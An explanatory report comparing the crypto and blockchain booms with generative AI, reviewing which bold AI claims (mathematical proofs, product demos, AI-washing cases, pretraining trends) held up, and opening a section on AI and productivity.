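Crypto is the most recent boom that people compare with generative AI. Some of the same investors put money into both, and some of the same machines were used for both. The term covers digital currencies such as bitcoin, other tradable tokens, and the blockchains that record who owns them. Lipnickas (2025), a marketing lecturer at the University of South Australia, argues in *The AI hype is just like the blockchain frenzy* that AI is repeating the blockchain boom of 2017. Lipnickas considers both technologies real innovations that companies adopted too widely and too soon. In a harsher version of the comparison, generative AI, like most tokens, will turn out to be good for little except speculation.

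### Money without a bank

Anyone can copy a computer file, so the owner of a digital coin could try to spend it twice. Banks prevent this by keeping everyone's accounts. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, prevents it without a bank. Thousands of computers each keep the full list of payments and add new ones in batches called blocks. Each block includes a hash of the previous block, a short code calculated from that block's contents. If someone alters an old payment, the code changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next block.

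To add a block, computers called miners race to find a number that gives the block a hash below a set limit. They can only guess, and the winner receives new bitcoins. To change a recorded payment, a cheat would have to redo this work for that block and every later one, faster than all the honest miners combined.

Blockchain was originally meant to let total strangers exchange electronic cash with no intermediary or regulator, according to Constellation Research's *Less Than 20% of Blockchain Pilots Progress to Production*. Few companies need that. They know their suppliers, have contracts with them, and can keep shared records in an ordinary database, which is faster and cheaper. A blockchain also can't verify that an entry is true. Some companies used one to track the ingredients of pet food, but if a supplier records salmon and ships something else, the blockchain preserves the false entry.

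### Token sales and iced tea

Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, can also run small programs called smart contracts. A start-up could write one that created a new token and sent it to anyone who paid in ether, Ethereum's own currency. These sales, called initial coin offerings, raised money for products that often did not exist yet. Deloitte counted three Ethereum projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2013 and 9,970 by mid-2017. The largest sale raised about $4 billion for a company called Block.one, whose terms stated that the tokens had no rights, uses or purpose. Buyers mostly hoped to resell the tokens for more.

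Bitcoin rose to nearly $20,000 during the boom and fell below $4,000 by December 2018, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US SEC Suspends Trading of Iced Tea Company that Pivoted to Blockchain*. The article describes most of the token projects as scams or as having no real use or product. Roubini and Byrne (2018) wrote in March of that year that even blockchain's defenders accepted that over half of the token sales had already failed.

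Companies with no connection to crypto joined in by changing their names. On December 21, 2017, the Long Island Iced Tea Corporation became Long Blockchain. It had no blockchain product, and Newsday's *Long Island Iced Tea changing name to Long Blockchain* reported that it would keep selling drinks. The company needed a higher share price because Nasdaq had warned two months earlier that it might remove the company, whose shares were worth less than $35 million in total.

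Long Blockchain's share price rose briefly. Fortune's *This Iced Tea Company Pivoted to Blockchain* (2017) gives the rise as 200% in its headline and six-fold, or 500%, in its text, while Fortune (2021) gives it as more than 380%. The figures probably differ because the price swung so widely that day. The company was still selling the same iced tea, so the rise was not evidence of what blockchains could do. The 2017 article described such changes of direction as a near-daily event among tiny listed companies. Nasdaq delisted Long Blockchain in February 2018, according to Baker McKenzie (2021), and the American securities regulator later charged three people with insider trading ahead of the announcement (SEC, 2021).

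### Collectibles and a failed exchange

Prices recovered, and a second boom peaked in 2021. Its novelty was the non-fungible token, or NFT, a unique blockchain entry that usually points to a picture or other file. Owning the entry usually doesn't include the copyright, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the picture. In March 2021 Christie's sold an NFT by the digital artist Beeple for $69.3 million. That month a crypto entrepreneur bought an NFT of the first tweet for $2.9 million. When he tried to resell it a year later for $48 million, the auction closed with a top bid of about $280. The tweet had always been free to read, so the NFT's price had depended almost entirely on what the next buyer might pay.

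FTX, a crypto exchange, reached a valuation of $32 billion in January 2022 and filed for bankruptcy that November. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his trading firm use customers' deposits, and about $8 billion was missing. An American court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. The failure is weak evidence about blockchains, because customers had given their money to a company that kept its own private accounts, the kind of intermediary that bitcoin was designed to make unnecessary. The failure does show how little investors checked, since well-known venture capital firms had backed FTX although it had no proper board.

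### Two cancelled business systems

Large companies had meanwhile tried using blockchains for ordinary business. In 2018 IBM and the shipping line Maersk launched TradeLens, a blockchain platform where shipping lines, ports and customs offices could share container documents. They announced its closure in November 2022. Maersk said that the platform was viable but that the industry had not cooperated enough to make it profitable. GetSetLive's *Blockchain Failure Case Studies*, a blog post, blames distrust between competitors. That explanation is plausible, because a shipping line gained little from TradeLens unless its rivals joined, and they were wary of a system that Maersk partly owned.

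The Australian stock exchange, ASX, cancelled its blockchain project in the same month. It had decided in 2017 to replace CHESS, the software that records who owns Australian shares, with a system based on blockchain ideas. After repeated delays, an outside review found serious problems with the design, and ASX wrote off about A$250 million. It later chose conventional software. Blockchains were invented to keep records without a trusted central record-keeper, but ASX already filled that role for the market.

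### Where the 90% figure comes from

Lipnickas writes that about 90% of business blockchain systems had failed by mid-2019. That number most likely comes from a June 2019 forecast by Gartner (2019) that 90% of companies' existing blockchain platforms would need replacing by 2021 to remain competitive and secure. Companies often replace software that works, so Gartner was not predicting failure. In the same press release, Gartner forecast that blockchain would add more than $3.1 trillion in business value by 2030.

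The Block's *90% of enterprise blockchain solutions will be obsolete by 2021*, citing the news site ITPro, reworded the forecast to say that 90% of the systems "will fail by 2021". The later claim that 90% had failed by mid-2019 appears to be this prediction misreported as a result, with the date of the press release.

Other 90% figures may have added to the confusion. In May 2019 Gartner predicted that 90% of blockchain projects in supply chains would suffer "blockchain fatigue" by 2023. Deloitte had found that only 8% of blockchain projects on GitHub were active, but it noted that about 90% of all GitHub projects become idle, so blockchain projects may not have been abandoned more often than others. Constellation Research estimated that 80% to 90% of business projects never got past a pilot. This estimate comes closest to a failure rate, although companies run pilots partly to find out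 which projects to abandon.

The 90% figure should therefore be dropped, but better evidence also shows that business blockchain disappointed. Researchers at the University of Cambridge studied 67 live networks in 2019. Ledger Insights reported that 71% of them each had a single founding company. According to Invesco, the study found that 77% had little in common with systems in which several parties must agree on the record. Companies were using these networks, but most were closer to ordinary databases, despite being called blockchains. In a Gartner survey of more than 3,000 technology chiefs, only 11% had deployed blockchain or planned to do so soon.

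### What lasted

Bitcoin has lasted, though its price collapsed in the first week of December 2026. On December 5 it fell to $40,906.74, its lowest price since January 2024 (EconoTimes, *Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74, On Course for Worst Week*, 2026). All cryptocurrencies were worth a total of $1.718 trillion that morning (Berkowitz, *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*, 2026). That was $203 billion less than a day earlier and nearly $2.7 trillion, or about 61%, below the peak in autumn 2025. Bitcoin had made up 55.3% of the market the day before.

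Bitcoin's price had been drifting down since a $6.3 billion breach at the exchange Binance in October, according to *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow* (Cabral, 2026). Then American security agencies urged companies to upgrade their encryption, amid reports that AI laboratories had made major advances in cryptography. Bitcoin fell almost 14% that Thursday before recovering slightly, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). Bitcoin owners authorise payments with digital signatures made from secret keys, so anyone with software that could work out a key could spend the owner's coins.

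Debt made the fall worse. Suppose a trader buys $100 of bitcoin with $20 of their own money and $80 of a lender's. A 20% fall wipes out the trader's share, so the lender sells the bitcoin to recover the loan, which pushes the price down further. Berkowitz reports that more than 500,000 traders had faced forced sales of this kind. The crash therefore reflects both a real question about whether the technology will stay secure and forced sales, which are not evidence either way.

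Even at that low, bitcoin cost twice as much as at its 2017 peak and ten times as much as in December 2018. People have found few uses for it as money. El Salvador made it legal tender in 2021, but few residents paid with it. In 2025, the government stopped requiring businesses to accept it as a condition of a loan from the International Monetary Fund. Most owners hold bitcoin as an investment, many of them through funds that American regulators approved in 2024.

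Stablecoins, tokens meant to stay at a fixed price, usually one dollar, have a better claim to everyday use. The issuer of a typical stablecoin takes a dollar for each token, holds it in safe assets such as US government debt, and returns it on request. The total in circulation passed $300 billion in October 2025. Traders use stablecoins to move between cryptocurrencies, people in countries with high inflation use them to hold dollars, and some workers and businesses use them to send money abroad when bank transfers would be slower or more expensive. The total volume of transfers is far larger than these everyday uses account for. Visa and the data firm Allium Labs examined $2.2 trillion of stablecoin transfers in April 2024 and classed only $149 billion, less than 7%, as genuine payments. The rest came largely from automated trading.

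Lipnickas adds tokenised assets, which are blockchain records that represent shares or property and can make them quicker and cheaper to trade. This use is practical but far narrower than the promise to transform every industry.

### From mining to AI computing

Companies have renamed themselves for AI too. The Singing Machine Company, which sold karaoke machines, became Algorhythm Holdings in 2024 after moving into AI software for freight. Applied Blockchain, which ran data centres for bitcoin miners, became Applied Digital in 2022 and later built data centres for AI. The practice predates both booms. Lashinsky (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that adding "dotcom" to a company's name once lifted its shares, and called AI the new catch-all phrase almost four years before ChatGPT was released.

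Fear of missing out also drove both booms. Lipnickas points to BuzzFeed, whose shares more than doubled in 2023 after it announced that AI would help write its quizzes, though the company continued to struggle. BuzzFeed resembles Long Blockchain because investors bought shares on the strength of an announcement. Lipnickas also cites the payments company Klarna, which said its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service staff, then hired people again after customer satisfaction fell. Klarna is a weaker parallel because, although it promised too much, it kept the chatbot for routine questions, whereas Long Blockchain never had a blockchain product.

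Some of the money behind crypto also went into AI. FTX and its trading firm put $500 million into Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Lawyers running the bankruptcy sold the stake in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion, which helped repay FTX's customers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz raised $4.5 billion for crypto in 2022 and has since become one of the best-known investors in AI.

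The hardware overlaps because crypto mining and AI both suit graphics chips, which perform thousands of simple calculations at once. Ether miners used them to try huge numbers of guesses, and neural networks use them to multiply large tables of numbers. But bitcoin miners moved long ago to chips that can only compute hashes, so a bitcoin miner that switches to AI can reuse its buildings and electricity supply but not its machines.

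CoreWeave reused crypto-mining hardware in its move to AI. Three commodities traders founded it in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto to mine ether with graphics chips. After crypto prices collapsed in 2018, they bought more chips cheaply from other miners and began renting out computing power, first for work such as film effects. They renamed the company in 2019. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, Ethereum changed how it adds blocks, which ended ether mining. CoreWeave's revenue grew from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024, and it listed on the stock market in March 2025.

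CoreWeave's history offers evidence both for and against the comparison. The company began by mining cryptocurrency and became an important supplier to AI companies, as one would expect if money moves from one boom to the next. But it also found customers who wanted to use its chips for their own computing. It had few of them, with Microsoft alone providing 62% of its revenue in 2024, and it was still making large losses.

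### Buying to use and buying to resell

A translation has value to someone who needs to read it, even if they can never sell it. A speculative token has value to its owner only if somebody else will buy it. Economists use this difference to define a bubble. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, split the price of an asset into two parts:

P = F + B.

F is today's value of the income the asset will produce, and B is whatever buyers pay beyond that because they expect to resell. In the simplest case, B has to grow at the return investors require, or they would put their money elsewhere. If investors want 10% a year, an asset that costs $50,000 and pays no income must sell for $55,000 next year and about $130,000 in ten years, so each buyer needs a later one who will pay more.

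By contrast, if an imaginary program saves a translator $3,000 a year for three years, those savings are worth about $7,460 today at the same 10% discount rate (3,000/1.1 + 3,000/1.1² + 3,000/1.1³), even if the licence forbids resale. The translator would still save $3,000 a year if the price of AI shares halved.

The formula slightly undervalues bitcoin, since money is useful even though it pays no income, and bitcoin can be used to send money across a border. It also makes AI look better than it should if applied only to the software, because people buy shares in AI companies hoping to sell them for more, just as people buy tokens. But an AI company's shares are separate from its product, while most tokens are both the investment and the product, so when buyers stop expecting a token's price to rise, hardly anyone has another reason to want it.

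### What a user can check

Blockchains are more dependable than language models in one respect. Anyone with a copy of bitcoin's records can confirm that every payment follows the rules, while a language model may give a wrong answer with no sign that it is wrong. But reliability at a narrow task does not seem to be enough to make a technology useful, since business blockchain should otherwise have done better.

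Buyers could not easily check whether a blockchain would help them. TradeLens could improve shipping only if much of the industry joined, so no single company could test this alone. By contrast, one person can try a chatbot in an afternoon. A programmer can run the code it writes, and an editor can compare its summary with the original. Checking takes time, as ALPAC found with machine translation, and some answers need an expert. But users can find out early that a tool doesn't help with their work and stop paying for it.

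The best blockchain sceptics used the same approach. *Fancy that* (Clarke, 2019) quotes Steve Wilson's 2016 complaint that blockchain "just doesn't do what most people seem to think it does". Readers could examine that claim about the technology. Clarke's own remark from that year, that the movement looked like a short bubble, has proved less accurate, since the market did not peak until 2025.

### Whose money comes in

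Crypto companies earn revenue, but much of it depends on speculation. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, earned most of its money from trading fees, and its revenue fell from $7.8 billion in 2021 to $3.2 billion in 2022 as prices dropped. Companies spent little on blockchain for their own operations. The research firm IDC projected $2.9 billion for 2019, according to BCG.

AI suppliers are selling far more. Wang and Chen report that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, took in $81.6 billion in a single quarter in early 2026, including $75.2 billion from data centres. These sales show that AI, unlike Long Blockchain, has a product behind the name. They don't prove that the chips' end users will pay enough, because Nvidia's customers are building ahead of demand and some are start-ups spending investors' money.

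Nvidia's own past is a reason for caution, because it shows that a supplier's record sales can come from a boom among its customers. In 2022 it paid $5.5 million to settle SEC charges that it had failed to tell investors how much crypto mining had boosted its sales of gaming chips in 2017. Those sales were real, but demand fell when mining became less profitable.

### The best case on each side

The comparison can hold even if AI is useful. Both technologies were built on a working invention, and in both booms people invested before anyone knew which uses would be profitable. Companies copied one another, and executives made promises that nobody could check yet. On this view, most AI projects will disappear as most blockchain pilots did, investors will lose heavily, and a smaller set of uses will remain. Lipnickas predicts roughly this, and the fate of CoreWeave's early competitors in crypto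 mining shows how quickly demand for expensive machines can vanish.

The case against the comparison is that generative AI has users with problems it solves better than existing tools, while business blockchain lacked users with a problem it could solve better than a database. In the translation results in the previous section, for example, general-purpose models did far better than established services on difficult texts. A reader benefits from a better translation without recruiting anyone else or expecting a profit. Crypto was in its second decade before stablecoins gave many people a practical reason to use it, and most crypto activity is still trading.

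The prediction that AI "will end like crypto" is also too vague to test, because crypto has had several different outcomes. Bitcoin's price crashed in 2018, recovered to many times its old peak, and was crashing again in December 2026. TradeLens closed for good, and stablecoins grew.

The evidence supports the comparison as a warning to investors and to companies that buy AI because their rivals have. It gives much less support to the idea that the technology itself is useless.

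## Which bold claims about generative AI came true?

Outsiders usually can't check an AI company's announcement, because the company picks the examples, runs the test and publishes the score. But anyone with enough training can check a mathematical proof for gaps. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive made a claim about mathematics that was refuted within days. A year later OpenAI and Anthropic made far bigger claims, which held up.

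### Ten problems that already had solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists them and labels each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more, all open for decades.

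Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he personally did not know of a paper that solved the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers by searching the literature. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had promoted the same work, acknowledged that the model had found only existing solutions, but added that searching the literature is hard.

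Bubeck had a point, because a paper can solve an Erdős problem without mentioning Erdős, using the vocabulary of another field, and a keyword search will miss it. Even the person who maintains the list didn't know about these solutions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) describes the ten problems as so obscure that few people had realised they were solved. Weil would have been right if he had written that GPT-5 had found ten forgotten solutions. The episode was evidence that the model could search well, but not evidence for or against its ability to prove anything new.

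### From student medals to Millennium problems

A few months before Weil's post, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Olympiad problems have known solutions and are designed to be solvable in a few hours, which isn't true of open problems. *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an early 2026 interview with the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt by the research group Epoch AI, covers whether AI could ever solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Each carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

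The first progress was on the Erdős list, where GPT-5.4 Pro solved problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. This time, an expert who knew the literature vouched for the result. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years on a related conjecture, said the proof was from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume of perfect proofs.

In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about whether a smoothly flowing fluid always stays smooth. Binder estimates the cost of computing at about $2.7 million. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results from a model it had not made public. It said a single agent had produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

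Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reviewed the release four days later. OpenAI counted 63% of the problems (about 234) as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Leech and colleagues judged at least three of the results to be at the level of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which they consider normal for research at this level.

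They also reported the number of failures, which announcements often omit. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. An earlier announcement had mentioned a success rate of 45%. Each result used very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing, before counting failed attempts. OpenAI needed about eleven attempts per result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost between $1,100 and $11,000 in total, which is still cheap for mathematical research.

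*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collects mathematicians' first reactions, which included a lot of shock. Tim Santens had considered one of the results, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his own geometric tricks in the solutions to two unrelated problems, and called those solutions deeply creative. His comment suggests that the model found some of the proofs by applying published ideas where nobody had thought to try them.

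These results may not earn anyone money, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of them. One was a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) did not expect anyone to deploy it soon. The usual method takes time proportional to n log n for n data points, and the new one replaces log n with log n raised to a power just below 1. By the formulas alone, the saving on a billion data points is less than one part in a billion. Aaronson still considered the release real progress, because mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for them.

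### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later came the best-known open problem in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function takes the value zero at infinitely many points, and Riemann proposed that all of them, apart from a simple family everyone understands, lie on one line. If so, a standard estimate of how many primes there are can never be far off. Write N(x) for the number of primes up to x and li(x) for the estimate, which is the integral of 1/ln t from 0 to x. The hypothesis implies that, for every x from 2,657 upwards,

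|N(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π).

There are 78,498 primes up to one million. The estimate is about 78,628, which is off by 130, and the formula allows an error of up to 550. Computers had checked enormous ranges like this one, but checking could not rule out an exception among larger numbers.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with Claude, the company's model. He published it as 17 million lines of code, with no paper. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Also on November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

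### How a computer can check a proof

Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language for writing definitions, theorems and every step of an argument as code exact enough for a computer to check. Lean's core is a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules of logic.

A simple example is the theorem that two even numbers add up to an even number. Lean's library defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some whole number r. Suppose a = r + r and b = s + s. The proof has to show that a + b has the same form, so it offers the number r + s, and the kernel checks that

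(r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s)

using rules about addition that it has already verified. If someone tried to show in the same way that two odd numbers add up to an odd number, the kernel would reject the file at the line where the equation failed. It would do so whoever the author was.

A reader can therefore accept the Riemann proof without trusting Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic, and without reading its 17 million lines. The reader does have to trust the kernel, but programmers can inspect it and write their own versions. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers the next day and found all the steps valid. A bug would have to affect all of those checkers to let a false proof through.

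People also have to check that the theorem in the file is the intended one, as Yates (2026) noted on the day of the announcement in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. If a definition is slightly wrong, the kernel will certify a true statement about something else. But the definitions are a tiny part of the code, and specialists can read them. The organisation that develops Lean and the one behind its main mathematical library both endorsed the proof of Riemann's original conjecture on November 21, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

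But the Lean check doesn't show how much of the work the AI did alone, so readers still have to rely on people's accounts. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) attributed the solution to Claude. Alpöge says he guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late on.

### Thirty-two out of a hundred

A few famous successes could be lucky or hand-picked, so Binder ranked open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of papers in zbMATH Open, the main index of mathematical literature. He did this for every year since 1975 and marked when each problem was resolved. In the six months to December 2026, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four, in 1984 and 2008.

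| Rank by mentions | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

The last column shows the chance that a given problem is solved in a given year. Before 2026, five of the top ten were solved in 51 years, or about 1% per problem per year. Since May, five of ten have been solved in a little over six months, a rate of 95% a year.

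Mentions measure how much people write about a problem, which only roughly reflects its importance or difficulty. Binder also used Anthropic's Fable model to help build the ranking. But the ranking is based on what mathematicians had already written, so no AI company could choose the problems to suit its model. A few errors wouldn't change the conclusion either, because even if a third of the 32 proofs turned out to be wrong, the remaining 21 would still be five times the old record.

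In the same data, Binder found that counterexamples, single cases that show a general statement to be false, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of what people had resolved over the previous decade. The share was also about a fifth in OpenAI's October release, at 78 out of 372. These figures contradict some people's speculation earlier in 2026 that language models were mainly good at counterexamples.

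### Staged videos

Product demonstrations are much easier to fake than proofs. In December 2023 Google released a six-minute video in which its new Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and comment on what it saw. When the person made the gestures for rock, paper and scissors, the model named the game at once. Google later confirmed to Bloomberg that it had given Gemini still images and typed prompts. For the hand gestures, it had shown Gemini all three pictures together, with a typed hint that it was a game.

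Gemini had produced the answers, but the video gave the false impression that the model could follow live video and speech. About a year later, paying ChatGPT users could point a phone camera at something and talk to ChatGPT about it. The video was still an overclaim in 2023, because a customer who bought access to Gemini that month could not have done what it appeared to show.

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as the first AI software engineer and said a video showed it completing a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer with a YouTube channel, compared the video with the job posting. The customer had asked for instructions on setting up existing software, but Devin had done something else, and some of the errors it fixed were in code it had written itself. Brown could find this out only because the job posting was public.

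### People behind the software

Some companies that advertised AI had little or none. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. Nate promised that AI would fill in the checkout pages of online shops. According to the indictment, the app automated effectively none of the purchases, and workers in the Philippines typed in the orders. The charges were unproven when prosecutors announced them. The SEC also brought a civil case on similar facts.

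Presto Automation sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders and said that it removed the need for human order-takers. In January 2025, the SEC found that people had to step in for the great majority of orders. In 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. Delphia had falsely told clients that it fed their spending and social media data into a predictive model.

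DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had a working chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, objected that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Its offence was closer to what Weil did than to what Saniger allegedly did, because it claimed a result it had not checked.

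These cases are weak evidence about what AI can do. If workers in the Philippines were filling in the forms, Nate's record shows almost nothing about how well software would have done. The cases are good evidence, though, that investors and customers often can't tell whether software or people did the work; a shopper who used Nate received the parcel either way.

### Tasks that were supposed to be out of reach

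Sceptics also made bold claims, some with dates. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They expected the best system to solve about 13% by the middle of 2022, but Google's Minerva solved 50%.

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. OpenAI's models answered that question correctly by the end of the year. One right answer doesn't refute LeCun's wider view that language models understand the physical world poorly, but it counts against the prediction he chose to illustrate it.

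The economist Bryan Caplan tested ChatGPT on his midterm exam in January 2023 and gave it a D. He bet that no AI would get an A on five out of six of his exams before 2029. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4, which got an A on the same midterm, as Caplan said publicly. His bet is a good model for a forecast because he specified the test, the grade and the deadline in advance.

In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Its prediction is harder to judge because he named no measure that would stop improving. He was right that larger models would keep producing false statements, but the title was badly wrong about progress in general.

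### The wall in pretraining

The most plausible forecast of a stall came in November 2024. News reports described disappointing results from OpenAI's next large model, and Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI published a record of that stage two years later, so readers can now check the forecast against it.

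The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative logarithm, and averages:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(i).

Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce the groundbreaking mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the right token thus rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

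METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

People who thought in 2024 that AI progress had hit a wall were partly right. GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). But these people were wrong to expect the models' abilities to level off too. GPT-4o and the later model o3 had about the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Most of the difference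 came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.

Measured ability even improved faster while pretraining was flat. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates a faster trend to early 2024, just when talk of AI hitting a wall was spreading. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete reliably, measured by how long an expert needs to do them. That length had been doubling about every seven months, but by April 2026 it was doubling every three to four, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026).

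METR's steep line is an unreliable basis for the opposite forecast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that it rests on a few models released within a few months, and that the ratio of seven could be anywhere from four to ten depending on how one fits the lines. Two capability indices show no matching jump in 2026. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its code sample was small.

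*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. Anthropic's figures, published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), fit this fairly well. Techkoll reports that METR reads them as showing that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 and that the later speedup was less clear. If this explanation is right, the wall of 2024 was largely one company's problem, which observers mistook for a limit of the method. The 2010 essay that declared speech recognition a dead end had made a similar error.

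### What outsiders could see at the time

The true claims did not sound more modest than the false ones. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis sounds far less likely than an app that fills in checkout forms. The announcer's reputation didn't help distinguish them either, since both the false claim of October 2025 and the real results of October 2026 came from OpenAI.

The useful difference between these claims was what came with the announcement. Riemann had stated Alpöge's problem 167 years earlier, so Alpöge could not have tailored it to his method, as the Georgetown team did with its sixty sentences. He released the whole proof, and strangers tested it within a day without Anthropic's help. Google's video and Nate's pitch to investors left out how the output was produced.

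A claim that people can check may still be false. Weil's claim was specific enough to check, and Bloom's reply showed that it was wrong. But a seller who names the problem and releases the full result runs a real risk of being corrected in this way. Weil could have avoided the correction by writing to Bloom first.

Mathematical results are unusually easy for outsiders to check, because a program can accept or reject a formal proof. No such program exists for a summary, a diagnosis or a marketing plan, and two competent people may disagree about whether one is any good. The successes of 2026 therefore show that the models can do very difficult reasoning where mistakes are detectable, but they are weaker evidence about work where nobody can easily spot a mistake.

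## Does generative AI make people more productive?

Most people use generative AI for tasks such as drafting emails, looking things up or fixing a program. A model can do this work well without saving much time. Productivity is how much useful work a person gets done in an hour, and an AI tool raises it only if it saves more time than people spend writing instructions, checking the answers and correcting mistakes. ALPAC similarly had to count the reader's time when it assessed machine translation in 1966.

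### More than a billion users

By late September 2026, more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI figures in Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). About 2.5 million businesses used OpenAI's products. More than 35 million people a week used ChatGPT Work or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, equal to about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

ChatGPT's growth has been fast but uneven. It had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI hoped to reach a billion by the end of that year but didn't until July 2026. In *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, 문 (2026) attributes the delay to competition from Google and Anthropic. If so, some of the users OpenAI had expected had gone to other chatbots.

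The best evidence on what people do with ChatGPT comes from its chat logs. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, used software to sort about 1.1 million conversations by topic without anyone reading them. Nearly 80% fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing. According to the United Nations University's summary, practical guidance, such as a workout plan or help with homework, made up about 29%, and people sent 2.5 billion messages a day in total. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so each sent an average of three to four messages a day.

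Writing was the most common use of ChatGPT at work, making up about 40% of work messages. In most writing requests, people asked it to edit, criticise or translate text they already had. Programming made up a small share of all messages. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

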